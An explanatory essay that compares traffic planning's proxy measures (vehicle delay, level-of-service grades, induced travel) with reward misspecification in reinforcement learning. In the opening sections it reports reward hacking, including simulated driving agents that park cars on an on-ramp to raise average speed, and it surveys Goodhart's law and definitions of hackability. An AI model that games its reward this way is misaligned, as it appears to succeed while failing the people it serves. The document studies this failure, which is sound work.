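# Traffic Planning's Proxy Measures and Their Lessons for Reward Design

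## What a proxy is, in traffic planning and in reinforcement learning

A proxy measure is a quantity people track and try to improve in place of something they care about but cannot easily measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning. For decades, American traffic planners have used vehicle delay, the time drivers lose to congestion and red lights, as a proxy for good transport. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. That score is a proxy whenever it differs from the result researchers want. In both fields, the proxy sometimes improves while the result people want gets worse.

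Suppose a city has a congested road, and its engineers measure the delay and add a lane to reduce it. Residents have the broader goal of reaching work, school and shops quickly and safely, whether or not they drive. The extra lane may help with that, but it also gives pedestrians a wider road to cross and may attract enough new driving to make the road congested again.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained programs to drive a few of the cars on a simulated highway. They wanted short commutes for everybody and scored the programs on the average speed of traffic as a proxy. The larger programs learned to stop their own cars on the on-ramp so that highway traffic never had to slow down for them.

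### Delay, miles driven and elasticity

Delay is the extra time a trip takes because something slows it, such as a queue or a red light. If an eight-minute drive takes twelve minutes at rush hour, the delay is four minutes, and a thousand such drives add up to about 67 vehicle-hours of delay. Engineers often report the average delay per vehicle, which they can convert to a letter grade for the road. A bus with forty passengers has the same weight in that average as a car with one.

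Vehicle miles traveled, or VMT, is the total distance that all vehicles drive in an area over some period. A thousand cars that each go ten miles produce 10,000 VMT. Judging a project by VMT can give the opposite result from judging it by delay. A new lane may cut delay but raise VMT, and converting a car lane to a bus lane may do the reverse.

Elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes in response to a 1% change in another. Road planners usually use the elasticity of VMT with respect to lane-miles (a road's length times its number of lanes). At an elasticity of 0.5, a city that adds 10% to its lane-miles gets about 5% more driving, so the average lane-mile carries about 4.5% less traffic. At an elasticity of 1, driving grows by the same percentage as lane-miles, and the average traffic per lane-mile stays the same.

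### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

The agent is the program that makes the choices, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. On the simulated highway, the state consists of the positions and speeds of cars, an action is some amount of acceleration or braking, and the reward might be the average speed at that moment.

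A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions in each situation. Training changes the policy, usually by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network, so that the agent collects more reward over time. The total it collects is the return, and designers commonly give later rewards less weight:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are successive rewards, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a car can hold its speed and earn 25, 25, 25 over three steps, or ease off early to let a jam dissolve and earn 20, 30, 30. With γ at 0.9, the return is 71.3 for easing off and 67.75 for holding speed, so training favors easing off. With γ at 0.3, the returns are 31.7 and 34.75, so training favors holding speed, even though the designers haven't changed the rewards.

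Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to show the agent what good driving looks like, which is both its attraction and its weakness. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper on public policy for these systems, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) trace the main risks to how designers specify the task. Before an automated vehicle can learn "good" behavior, somebody has to define good traffic flow, and they argue that such a definition often amounts to a public policy decision.

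### True objective, proxy and reward hacking

The true objective, or true reward, is what the designers or the public want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy is the measurable quantity that an agency or an agent optimizes in its place. Reward misspecification is any difference between an agent's training reward and the true objective. Some differences are trivial, such as measuring time in minutes instead of hours. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "reward misspecification" only when the proxy ranks outcomes differently from the true objective.

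Sensible people choose proxies that later fail, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, have a plausible account of why. Designers picture ordinary behavior and look for a quantity that tracks the objective there. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed looks like a fine thing to reward. Laidlaw and colleagues call the ordinary behavior the base policy. For them a reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking then has a definite threshold: it occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. In symbols,

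J(π, R) < J(π₀, R),

where J is the expected return, R the true reward, π the new policy and π₀ the base policy.

A positive correlation between a proxy and its goal is weaker evidence than it looks, because it describes outcomes from a time when nobody was optimizing the proxy. A decision should depend on what each available policy would bring about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) draws this distinction and adds that not every proxy becomes harmful when optimized.

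In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues had earlier proposed a much stricter test. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank any pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that can clean three rooms of equal worth. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom passes because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A reward for cleaning only the attic fails because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Almost no proxies pass this test, and Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may randomize its actions freely, the only ones that do are those that order all policies exactly as the true reward does and those where one of the two rewards ranks every policy equally. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability in this sense is not enough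 to determine whether the trained policy does good or harm.

The base policy supplies that missing threshold, but the verdict then depends on the starting point. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophy paper on when maximizing a proxy does damage, gives a toy example. True value is the sum of two goods, happiness and beauty, but resources are limited and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing the proxy takes happiness to about 4.25 and beauty to zero, for a total of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who began with 3 of each, a total of 6, and a slight gain for someone who began with 2 of each, a total of 4. If happiness stands for the speed of cars and beauty for everything else a street provides, the same widening policy could ruin a lively main street and leave a neglected one a little better off.

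### Goodhart's law and four ways a proxy fails

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a reliable statistical pattern is likely to collapse when policymakers start using it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording, which Braganza, John and colleagues credit to Strathern (1997): when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Neither version explains why the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Its examples involve wind speeds, school tests and dead cobras, but it is easy to imagine a traffic example of each mechanism.

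The mildest is selection on noise, or regressional Goodhart, which arises whenever the proxy equals the goal plus some error. If a city tries new signal timings at 200 intersections, measures delay for a week at each, and copies the timing with the best result, the winning intersection probably had both a good timing and a quiet week. The city still gains from copying the timing, but somewhat less than the test suggested. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that the size of the effect depends on the errors. Normally distributed errors do little damage. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal itself, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A broken detector that registers no waiting cars would produce such an error, and the timing at its intersection would be rated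 best however long the real queue was.

Extremal Goodhart is a different failure, in which optimization pushes the system outside the range where the relationship between proxy and goal was observed. On ordinary days, faster traffic means people arrive sooner, but traffic is fastest on a nearly empty road, which carries hardly anyone. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between selection on noise and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate because behavior changes abruptly. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking fits this mechanism closely, since the correlation it assumes between proxy and true reward holds only in situations the base policy reaches.

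In causal Goodhart, the intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a builder who uses a model of wind speeds to choose a windy region, then puts up so many windmills that they alter the wind. Similarly, a planner might see that roads with spare lanes have little delay and add lanes to a crowded road. If the new lanes draw new trips, the link between spare lanes and low delay can break, even if the planner's measurements are perfect.

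Gaming, or adversarial Goodhart, requires a second party with its own goals. For example, a developer whose permit depends on a forecast of delay might schedule the traffic count for a school holiday. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this category is too broad to be much use. It also doubts that Goodhart had selection on noise in mind. The breadth matters for learning agents, which can appear to cheat but, unlike the developer, have no private interests. A program that raises average speed by parking its cars is only optimizing the reward that its designers wrote, so the extremal and causal mechanisms describe its behavior better.

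### Wrong weights, a different concept, too narrow a scope

The variants of Goodhart's law describe what happens to a proxy when it is optimized. Pan and colleagues classify proxies by how they differ from the true objective, which a designer can check before training.

A misweighted proxy includes the right concerns in the wrong proportions. If the true objective combines short commutes with gentle acceleration, which reduces carbon emissions, a reward with too small a penalty on acceleration allows too much pollution. An ontological misspecification uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. For example, one can define congestion as long commutes or as low average speed, but the parked cars on the on-ramp show that average speed can be high while commutes are long. A scope misspecification measures over too small an area or too short a time. A city that cannot afford to monitor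 speeds on every road might monitor only its highways, and so push congestion onto local streets.

A road agency can make all of these mistakes with one measure. Average delay per vehicle at one intersection in the busiest hour gives bus passengers too little weight, substitutes the speed of a trip for the ability to reach places, and leaves out the next intersection.

A proxy that omits a concern altogether is harder to classify. One could say it gives that concern a weight of zero, but Pan and colleagues label a pandemic reward that omits political cost as ontological, while Neth treats omission as a separate type. Neth discusses a theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about a model in which every feature of the world takes resources to provide. If the proxy omits some features, full optimization drives each of them to its lowest possible value, because any resources spent on them could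 have raised the proxy further. This is why beauty went to zero in the toy example.

A misspecified reward does not always do harm, though. Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified rewards across four simulated settings, and optimizing five of the nine lowered the true reward. In their traffic simulations, penalizing lane changes too lightly did damage, but penalizing acceleration too lightly did not.

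### What a planning agency can teach about a learning agent

An agency that widens roads to cut delay and an agent that parks cars to raise average speed both act to improve a number, and their surroundings respond. Drivers' response to a new lane is an example of what Gilbert and colleagues call exo-feedback, where the wider domain shifts in response to a policy after its deployment. A designer who knows the road case has a reason to ask which responses a training simulator leaves out. The traffic record can suggest mechanisms like this to check for even though it is an open question whether proxy failures in such different fields share one underlying mechanism or only look alike. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) takes up that question across economics, academia, machine learning and ecology.

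The comparison cannot be used to estimate how often proxies fail. Traffic cases become well known largely because something went wrong, and a delay target that worked tolerably would attract few critics. Pan and colleagues deliberately misspecified the nine rewards in their simulations, so their result of five out of nine does not indicate how often an ordinary reward fails. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that experienced developers expect most reward functions to have exploitable loopholes, but they base this working assumption on practice rather than a count.

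The two fields also differ in how intensively they search. Manheim and Garrabrant note that how much Goodhart effects matter depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. Public hearings and budgets limit the number of projects a highway department builds in a year, while a training run can try variations on a policy until its computing budget runs out. A proxy that worked for decades in road building could therefore fail within hours in training.

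## How vehicle delay became a letter grade for roads

Level of service, or LOS, is a grade from A to F for how easily cars move along a road or through an intersection. At a traffic signal, it depends mainly on the average delay per vehicle. The letters come from the *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference on how much traffic a road can carry. Engineers first used them to describe conditions, but over the following decades highway departments, cities and environmental reviewers made them a test that projects had to pass.

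### From capacity to six letters

Two federal engineers, O.K. Normann and Powell Walker, wrote most of the manual's first edition, which came out in 1950. They defined "possible capacity" as the most vehicles that could pass a point in an hour under prevailing conditions. "Practical capacity" was a lower figure, the most that could pass before crowding caused "unreasonable delay, hazard, or restriction to the drivers' freedom to maneuver." Practical capacity sounded like a physical limit, but it already depended on someone's judgment of how much delay drivers should put up with.

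According to Kittelson's *Historical Overview of the Committee on Highway Capacity and Quality of Service*, many members of the committee in charge of the Highway Capacity Manual came to want a single definition of capacity and a separate term for the quality of the drive. By early 1963 they had voted for the term "level of service" without agreeing on how to apply it, and five federal employees worked out the letter grades.

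The five committee members who defined the grades started with freeways. E stood for the older measure of possible capacity, C for practical capacity, and B for the practical capacity expected in the countryside. D was the heaviest traffic that engineers saw roads sustain in everyday use, especially in California. The members added A because Charles Noble, chief engineer of the New Jersey Turnpike, wanted a better standard than practical capacity for a toll road. They added F as an afterthought, for traffic that had broken down. The committee argued about the levels so passionately that one of the five joked that God must have created "the Heavens, the Earth, and Five Levels of Service."

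The engineers relied heavily on their own sense of what drivers would tolerate. Kittelson reports that in the years after 1965, critics often said the measures behind the letters were unreliable indicators of driver satisfaction. Roess, Vandehey and Kittelson write in *Level of Service* that the manual first included material directly about users' perceptions in its 2010 edition.

### How a description became a pass mark

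A highway designer has to decide how many lanes to build, and a target grade makes that decision routine. Under the Montana Department of Transportation's *Level of Service Criteria*, for example, designers select a grade and a busy-hour traffic volume, then size the road to carry that volume at that grade. Once a road has a target, any lower grade counts as a failure, even if the people who use the road don't mind. *More on the engineering metric that has an outsize impact* (2016), from the advocacy group Transportation for America, suggests that states adopted LOS quickly partly because it suited their goals in the 1960s of building the interstates and giving priority to cars.

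All 41 transportation departments that answered a survey for the National Academies' *Traffic Capacity Level of Service* (2025) use LOS. Most aim for D in urban areas and C in rural areas, but the passing grade varies. At rush hour, an urban signal with an average delay of 60 seconds meets Missouri's standard of E but fails New York State's standard of D. In Illinois, a forecast that an intersection will get an E or F even with conventional improvements can justify building an interchange.

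The same letters spread to private development through the traffic impact study, a forecast of how much a project will worsen nearby intersections. Maryland requires developers to offset the impact if their project pushes an acceptable intersection below D. Washington State makes local governments write LOS standards for major state highways into their comprehensive plans. Some places have "concurrency" rules, which restrict new development where the roads cannot carry the added traffic at the required grade. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Multi-Modal Level-of-Service Indicators* criticizes these rules for writing a preference for road expansion into law.

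California went further and treated delay as an environmental harm. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires public agencies to identify a project's significant environmental effects and reduce them where they can. The state's guidelines for the act called for LOS as a key measure of transportation impacts. According to *Revising Transportation Analysis Practices*, from Santa Clara County's transportation authority (VTA), LOS dominated these reviews from the 1970s to the late 2010s. Many cities' general plans also required a minimum LOS grade.

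Under these rules, San Francisco had to show that a new bus lane or bike lane would not inconvenience drivers, according to Streetsblog SF's *The Beginning of the End for Level of Service* (2013). Staff at the city's own transportation authority had already concluded in SFCTA's *Strategic Analysis Report on Transportation System Level of Service (LOS) Methodologies* (2003) that LOS for cars needed to be supplemented with better measures for every other mode. Hoy's *Rethinking Level of Service* notes that New York City also uses LOS in its environmental reviews.

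### From a traffic count to a letter

To grade a signal, engineers count cars during the morning and evening rush and find the busiest hour. They then multiply the count from the busiest 15 minutes of that hour by four to get an hourly flow rate. If one lane serves 360 cars in its busiest hour, 100 of them in the busiest 15 minutes, the flow rate is 400 cars an hour.

The lane's capacity, c, is the rate at which cars would cross if the light stayed green, times the green share of the signal's cycle. If 1,800 cars an hour could cross on a permanent green, and the light is green for a quarter of a 150-second cycle, c is 450 cars an hour. The ratio of flow to capacity, X, is then 400/450, or 0.89. In NCHRP's *Signalized Intersection Analysis Methodology*, a guide from a national highway research program, the current manual's formula for delay has two main parts. For an isolated signal with fixed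 timing, random arrivals, no queue at the start and X no greater than 1, they reduce to

d₁ = 0.5C(1 − g/C)² / (1 − X·g/C)

d₂ = 900T[(X − 1) + √((X − 1)² + 4X/(cT))]

C is the cycle length and g the green time, both in seconds, and T is the analysis period in hours, here 0.25. The first part, d₁, is the average wait if cars arrived at a steady rate, which comes to 54 seconds. The second part, d₂, is the extra wait caused by uneven arrivals, about 22 seconds. The total is 76 seconds, which corresponds to a grade of E.

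| Average delay per vehicle | Grade |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or less | A |
| Over 10, up to 20 | B |
| Over 20, up to 35 | C |
| Over 35, up to 55 | D |
| Over 55, up to 80 | E |
| Over 80 | F |

A lane whose flow exceeds its capacity gets an F regardless of its delay. To grade a whole intersection, engineers average the delay over all the vehicles that use it. A traffic document from the City of SeaTac, drawing on the 2010 manual, describes delay at a signal as itself a "surrogate measure for driver discomfort and fuel consumption."

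In Streetsblog SF's *Paradise Lost Part I* (2009), the geographer Jason Henderson says the early thresholds were engineers' assumptions about what made motorists uncomfortable. As evidence, he notes that the 2000 manual raised the threshold for an F from 60 seconds to 80. Most of that increase reflects a change in how delay was measured. The old threshold counted only time spent stopped, while the new one also counts time lost slowing down and speeding up. This adds roughly 30% to the measured delay, so 60 seconds on the old scale is about 78 on the new one. Henderson's broader point still holds, because neither threshold was based on evidence that drivers stop tolerating delay there.

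Planners usually grade a road on its forecast traffic as well as its current traffic. Missouri typically looks 20 years ahead, and *Performance Measures*, from NACTO, an association of city transportation officials, gives a range of 20 to 30 years. Over that time, small differences in assumed growth can change the grade. If the same lane carries only 80 cars in its busiest quarter-hour, the average delay is about a minute. If traffic grows by 0.5% a year for 20 years, the delay rises to about 66 seconds, which is still an E. At 1.5% a year it reaches 89 seconds, and the lane fails. Transportation for America objects that a road forecast to fail gets its failing grade today, even if it currently has spare capacity.

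### A full bus counts as one vehicle

Suppose two streets cross at a signal. In the busiest period, one carries 10 buses and 90 cars, and the other carries 300 cars. Each bus holds 40 people and each car holds one. The city can choose between two signal plans, and the second gives more green time to the street with the buses.

| | Delay on bus street | Delay on car street | Average per vehicle | Average per person |
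|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 55 s | 25 s | 32.5 s (C) | 43.6 s |
| Plan 2 | 25 s | 45 s | 40.0 s (D) | 32.6 s |

Plan 1 has less delay per vehicle and earns a better letter grade, but Plan 2 has 11 seconds less delay per person. If the city requires a C, it must reject the plan that saves its residents more time. Delay per vehicle is a misweighted proxy, in Pan and colleagues' terms.

The grade for motor vehicles gives no weight to pedestrians and cyclists, so a longer wait to cross the street doesn't change it, and neither does a crash. The manual now has separate grades for walking, cycling and transit, but between 15 and 20 of the surveyed departments, depending on the type of facility, have no specific method for evaluating those modes. Separate grades can also repeat the original mistake. As Streetsblog USA's *The Problem With Multi-Modal Level of Service* (2013) explains, the transit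 grade treats crowding as purely bad, so a new building near a busy bus route can lower it, while a remote subdivision whose residents never take the bus does not.

### A busy corner fails and a remote one passes

Suppose the lane with the 76-second delay is in a city center where the pass mark is E. A developer proposes 100 apartments on a vacant lot nearby, a type of project planners call infill. Many residents would walk or take transit, and the building would add only four cars to the lane in the busiest quarter-hour. Those four cars would raise the average delay to 82 seconds, and the junction would fail.

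Another developer proposes 100 houses beyond the edge of the city. The nearest signal has a 60-second cycle and is green for half of it. In the busiest quarter-hour, 50 cars use the lane that the new residents would take. The houses add 40 more, ten times as many as the apartments add downtown. Delay rises from 9.0 to 10.7 seconds and the grade drops from A to B, so the project passes easily.

Now suppose the apartments generate 300 car trips a day averaging 4 miles, and the houses 900 trips averaging 12 miles. The apartments, which are the failing project, add 1,200 vehicle miles a day, a ninth of the 10,800 that the houses add.

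The city may ask the apartment developer to widen the junction or shrink the building. Earlier projects used up most of the spare capacity, but the developer who arrives when little is left has to pay. Tumlin (2016) calls this fault "Last One In" in *Defining and Measuring Success*, a set of slides on LOS reform. Mitchell and Milam (2016) warn in *Smart Transportation Metrics for Smart Growth* that the wrong metric can create undesirable incentives. Here, a developer who wants to avoid the cost has good reason to build where the roads are empty.

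The study has two kinds of misspecification. Its neglect of land use is an error of scope, because it covers only nearby junctions and so leaves out miles driven elsewhere and the distance between the new homes and everything their residents need. Its omission of trip length is an ontological error, because delay is a different concept from the effort of reaching a destination. Trip length would be missing even if the study covered the entire region. Someone who drives 40 miles to work on an open freeway has no delay, while someone who drives two miles and sits at a light for four minutes has four minutes of it.

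Grading by the busiest minutes is also too narrow in scope. In the National Academies survey, 76% of the departments that answered for traffic impact studies use the peak hour, and another 16% use a 15-minute period. A road wide enough for the worst quarter-hour has spare room for most of the day and all night, when its width makes speeding easier and crossing on foot harder. The method also ignores downstream congestion, according to a County of Monterey document, so a signal can get a good grade by sending cars quickly into the next queue.

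### The critique by Dumbaugh, Tumlin and Marshall

Tumlin, Dumbaugh and Marshall (2014), who are engineers and planners, argue against LOS in their own profession's journal, the *ITE Journal* of the Institute of Transportation Engineers. They deny that performance measures are objective. To say that a roadway has failed, they write, is "not a descriptive statement, it is a call to action" (quoted in Streetsblog SF's *Exposing the Deep-Seated Bias in Transportation Decision Making*, 2014). They think reliance on LOS depends on two assumptions, that congestion harms a region's economy and that enough investment in roads and traffic operations could eliminate it.

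To counter the idea that congestion drags down the economy, they cite Dumbaugh's earlier finding that every 10% increase in traffic delay per person went with a 3.4% increase in GDP per person, according to CU Connections' *CU Denver study exposes bias in transportation system design*, a news release from Marshall's university. The finding counts against treating low delay as a sign of economic health, but it doesn't show that delay is harmless. Thriving cities attract traffic, as the three researchers say, so a city might be richer still with less of it. Marshall responds to the idea that investment could end congestion by pointing to induced travel, the extra driving that follows when a city adds road capacity.

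They also propose testing a measure by comparing the projects it would lead to with the projects the public wants. If the two differ substantially, the measure is wrong. This test is practical because an agency can apply it without having to quantify good transport. But the result depends on who speaks for the public. Residents of a street and commuters who drive through it may want opposite things, and only the residents are likely to attend the hearing.

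### The case for grading delay

Delay does real harm, much of it to people who did not cause it. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Transportation Cost and Benefit Analysis II* (2022) notes that on a road near capacity, each additional vehicle causes more delay for others than for its own driver. In the apartment example, the four new drivers wait a total of about 330 seconds in the busiest quarter-hour, but they add about 565 seconds to the total wait of the hundred drivers who were already there. A city that ignored delay would let the developer cause this harm without paying for it. The LOS test is flawed because it counts this harm but leaves out larger ones.

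LOS is also easy to compute. The committee kept every method in the 1985 manual simple enough for pencil and paper, and although engineers now use software, rush-hour counts still provide most of the data they need. A single junction takes little work, but a large environmental review can cover many junctions under several forecasts, which may explain why the City and County of San Francisco's *ALIGN* page calls LOS expensive to calculate. Data for other measures were also harder to get. Streetsblog LA's *Engineers to U.S. DOT* (2016) reports that the Institute of Transportation Engineers, while urging the federal government to look beyond solo drivers, conceded that the focus on them was understandable for the moment given the data available.

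Letter grades also make comparison easy. A council member with no training in engineering can see that D is worse than B, and about 34 of the 41 surveyed departments use LOS to explain impacts to the public. But the same letter can mean different delays at different types of intersection. F starts at 80 seconds of delay at a signal but 50 seconds at a stop sign, and Minnesota's highway department uses LOS only to compare intersections of the same type.

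The legal argument for LOS may matter most to the agencies. A city that makes a developer pay for a turning lane may have to justify the demand in court, and a published national method with fixed cutoffs is easier to defend than a planner's opinion. That protection may be weakening. In *Transportation Agencies*, Litman (2023) discusses an article by two professors, Kristina Currans and Kenneth Stahl, that asks whether traffic studies are "junk science" that doesn't belong in court. Litman warns agencies to improve their models or prepare for lawsuits.

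### How much of the road building came from the metric

The federal government never required any of this. *Level of Service on the National Highway System* (Mooney, 2016), a Federal Highway Administration memo, confirmed that the agency has no minimum LOS for projects on the country's main highways and regards the values in the standard design guide as guidance only. State officials still tell the public that they "have to preserve the level of service," a phrase so common that Transportation for America's *Things DOTs say* answers it at length. Many of these officials are following their own design manuals, which they could change.

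Money and politics would have produced many wide roads even without letter grades. In 1956, years before anyone graded a road with a letter, Congress agreed to pay 90% of the cost of the interstates, which gave states a strong reason to build. The Virginia Tech master's thesis *Level of Service* (2025) traces car-centered planning to three moments of federal decision-making and treats LOS as one of the mechanisms that kept it going. Its Marxist framework won't persuade everybody, but the interstate program alone shows that LOS was not the original cause.

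A bus line on Van Ness Avenue in San Francisco is better evidence that the metric itself had an influence, because voters wanted the line and approved a sales tax in 2003 to fund it and other projects. The city planned to open the line by late 2009, but by 2014 the opening date had slipped to 2018. *The Many Benefits of 'Level of Service' Reform* (Brasuell, 2014) summarizes an article by the journalist Eric Jaffe that uses the line as its example of how LOS obstructs projects. Even here, a poor grade could obstruct the project only if a statute or a plan attached a consequence to it. LOS also can't explain the whole delay, since buses began running in 2022, six years after San Francisco dropped LOS from its environmental reviews. California's later switch from delay to miles driven is a more direct test of the metric's influence, because it changed the measure across an entire state.

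Agencies also treat LOS more as a constraint than as a quantity to maximize, which probably limited the damage. A highway department with a standard of D has little reason to pay for an A, so it tends to stop widening roads once the forecast reaches D. The learning agents in Pan and colleagues' highway simulation, by contrast, were rewarded for every further increase in average speed.

A pass mark also distorts decisions by making the cutoff matter more than the delay. Oregon's transportation department told the National Academies that LOS is easy to manipulate because minor adjustments to the inputs can decide whether a project meets its target. In the apartment example, a traffic count two cars lower would have turned the F back into an E. Beyond the cutoff, the grade gives no incentive to limit delay, because a signal with a delay of 85 seconds and one with a delay of 200 seconds both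 get an F. Nineteen of the 41 departments do not consider how severe congestion is once a road has failed.

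## Induced travel: how driving responds to new road capacity

Induced travel is the net increase in driving across a network after an agency adds road capacity. It weakens the case for widening roads to cut delay, because the added driving takes up some or all of the new space. On interstate highways in American cities, the best estimates suggest that driving eventually grows by about the same percentage as lane-miles, which leaves traffic about as slow as before.

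### How people respond to a faster road

A new lane on a busy road makes trips faster, so people who had been avoiding the road start to use it. Where nobody wants to drive more, a new lane has little effect. In 1962 the economist Anthony Downs described how a widened freeway fills up again at rush hour as people switch to it from other routes, other times of day and other modes, such as trains. Manville (2024), in *Induced Travel Estimation Revisited*, recounts that Downs expected a minority of "explorers" to discover the faster route while most drivers, the "sheep," kept to their routines. Many of those drivers may now find faster routes through satellite navigation, so a widened road may fill up sooner.

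People also change where they go and how often. A household might drive to a better supermarket farther away, or make a trip it would otherwise have skipped. As early as 1928, a Los Angeles official observed that new streets filled at once with cars that had "reposed more in their garages than they utilized the streets."

New road capacity also affects where people live and where businesses locate, but these changes happen more slowly. If a wider road makes the edge of a region easier to reach, developers may build houses there, and the people who buy them will probably drive farther to work. Companies that depend on trucks may expand near the highway, and better roads may attract people from other regions. The full response takes 10 to 20 years, so researchers usually estimate short-run and long-run effects separately.

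The size of the response also depends on the project. A new road to open land gives people access to places they could not easily reach before, while an extra lane through a built-up area mostly speeds up trips they could already make. Adding a second lane in each direction to a mountain road can have an unusually large effect because drivers can then pass slow trucks. A bridge can even reduce driving if it replaces a long detour and doesn't attract too many new trips.

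### Diverted traffic and new driving

Suppose a city widens ten miles of freeway and then counts 10,000 more cars a day along the whole stretch. Of these, 6,000 used to take a parallel street of the same length, and the other 4,000 weren't on the road before. The freeway has gained 100,000 vehicle miles a day and the street has lost 60,000. But the street is now emptier and faster, so it attracts 3,000 new trips a day, which add back 30,000 miles. Across the network, driving has grown by 70,000 miles a day.

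A traffic count on the freeway would overstate the new driving in this example by 30,000 miles. Subtracting the drivers who came from the street would leave 40,000 miles, which is too low because it misses the trips that replaced theirs. The city has to measure driving across the whole network and compare it with how much people would have driven without the project. The residents of a new suburb would have lived and driven somewhere else, so only the difference in their driving counts as induced travel.

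Downs argued that widening a road could fail to relieve rush-hour congestion even if nobody drove more, because drivers could switch from other routes and times and fill the new lanes.

### Duranton and Turner's estimate

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, compared 228 US metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Their basic equation is

ln Q = a + ρ ln R + bX + ε,

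where Q is the amount of driving on an area's interstates and R is the total length of their lanes. X stands for other characteristics of the area, such as population, terrain and climate, and ε for everything the two economists could not measure. The coefficient ρ is the elasticity.

Estimating ρ is difficult because governments do not place roads at random. If they build where traffic is already growing, the estimate will be too high because it will include driving that would have happened without the new lanes. If they build in declining areas to prop up the economy, the estimate will be too low.

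To get around this problem, Duranton and Turner used instrumental variables, which are things that affect how many lanes a metropolitan area has but have no other connection to how much people drive there today. They chose three: the routes of major exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850, the railroads of 1898, and the interstate routes in a 1947 federal plan. These routes help predict today's lanes because explorers looked for easy ways across the country, many abandoned railroads became roads, and the government built much of the 1947 plan. Duranton and Turner first predicted each area's lanes from these old maps, then estimated how driving varied with the predicted lanes.

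The method works only if the old maps have no other link to modern driving. Larger cities got more highways in the 1947 plan and also have more traffic, so the comparison has to control for population. It also has to control for terrain, because a mountain pass might have attracted both explorers and today's long-distance trucks. With these controls, the three instruments together give an elasticity of 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2. Used separately, the 1947 plan gives 1.10, the railroads 1.03 and the expeditions 0.75, each less precise than the combined estimate.

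Simpler methods give similar answers. Comparing areas without instruments produces an elasticity of 0.86, and comparing changes within each area over time produces 1.00. The estimate rises with the instruments, but it should have fallen if governments had mainly built roads where traffic was booming. Duranton and Turner take the rise as a sign that new lanes tended to go to areas with less demand for driving.

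Between 1983 and 2003, the average area's interstate lanes grew by about 12%, while driving on them more than doubled. At an elasticity of 1, the new lanes account for about 12 percentage points of that growth, so an elasticity near 1 does not mean that new lanes caused most of it. Road capacity still seems to be a major influence on how much people drive. *Research Shows More Roads = More Driving* (Litman, 2025) describes a national study that found capacity had a larger effect on driving per person than income or fuel prices did.

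Duranton and Turner also estimated where the extra interstate driving came from.

| Source | Share of the extra driving |
|---|---|
| More driving by households | 9–39% |
| More driving by trucks | 19–29% |
| People moving to the area | 5–21% |
| Traffic diverted from other major roads | 0–10% |

These ranges are wide. The household survey did not record which roads people used, so the low figure is based on spreading their extra driving over all roads and the high figure on putting it all on interstates. Together, the four sources account for between a third and almost all of the total. The small share for diversion is the most surprising, but Duranton and Turner had no usable data on local streets, so they could not tell how much traffic came from them.

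If drivers fill any space that opens up, then persuading some of them to take the bus should not reduce traffic for long. Duranton and Turner tested this and found no evidence that areas with more buses had less driving on their interstates. One of their instruments for this test was the 1972 Democratic vote, which they used on the grounds that it predicted later spending on transit. They acknowledge that this instrument is harder to defend than the old maps, since places that voted Democratic could differ in other ways that affect driving.

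### Later estimates and smaller roads

Most later research on major roads has also found an elasticity of about 1. Manville's review includes studies of 93 Japanese urban areas and 545 European cities that used old maps as instruments and found elasticities slightly above 1. Hymel (2019) got about the same result for US states with a very different instrument, the seniority of each state's representatives on the congressional committees that fund roads. Jamey Volker's April 2025 review reports that 10% more capacity leads to 3% to 8% more VMT in the short run and 8% to 10% or more in the long run.

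Two older California studies are outliers. Cervero (2002) examined 24 freeway widenings and estimated an elasticity of about 0.4. Mokhtarian and colleagues (2002) compared 18 widened stretches of freeway with similar stretches that were not widened, and found no induced traffic. Manville argues that neither result is a good guide to a region's total driving, because both studies looked only at the widened corridors and so missed new trips on other roads. Cervero also treated the 24 projects as independent, although 19 of them were pieces of larger projects in four counties. Mokhtarian and colleagues had traffic data only from 1976 on, after most of the widenings had opened. One of their comparison stretches was almost 40 miles from the freeway it was matched with.

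The evidence on smaller roads is thinner. For major urban roads other than interstates, Duranton and Turner found elasticities of 0.67 to 0.89, but their instruments did not work for these roads, so the figures may reflect where governments chose to build. *Exploring the Induced Travel Effects from Minor Arterials, Auxiliary Lanes, and Interchanges* (Volker, Kim and Hernandez Rios, 2025) reviews eight studies that include minor arterials, the roads one step below the main ones. These studies suggest a response similar to that on larger roads, but none of them separates minor arterials from other roads. There is little research on interchanges or on auxiliary lanes, the short lanes that connect one ramp to the next.

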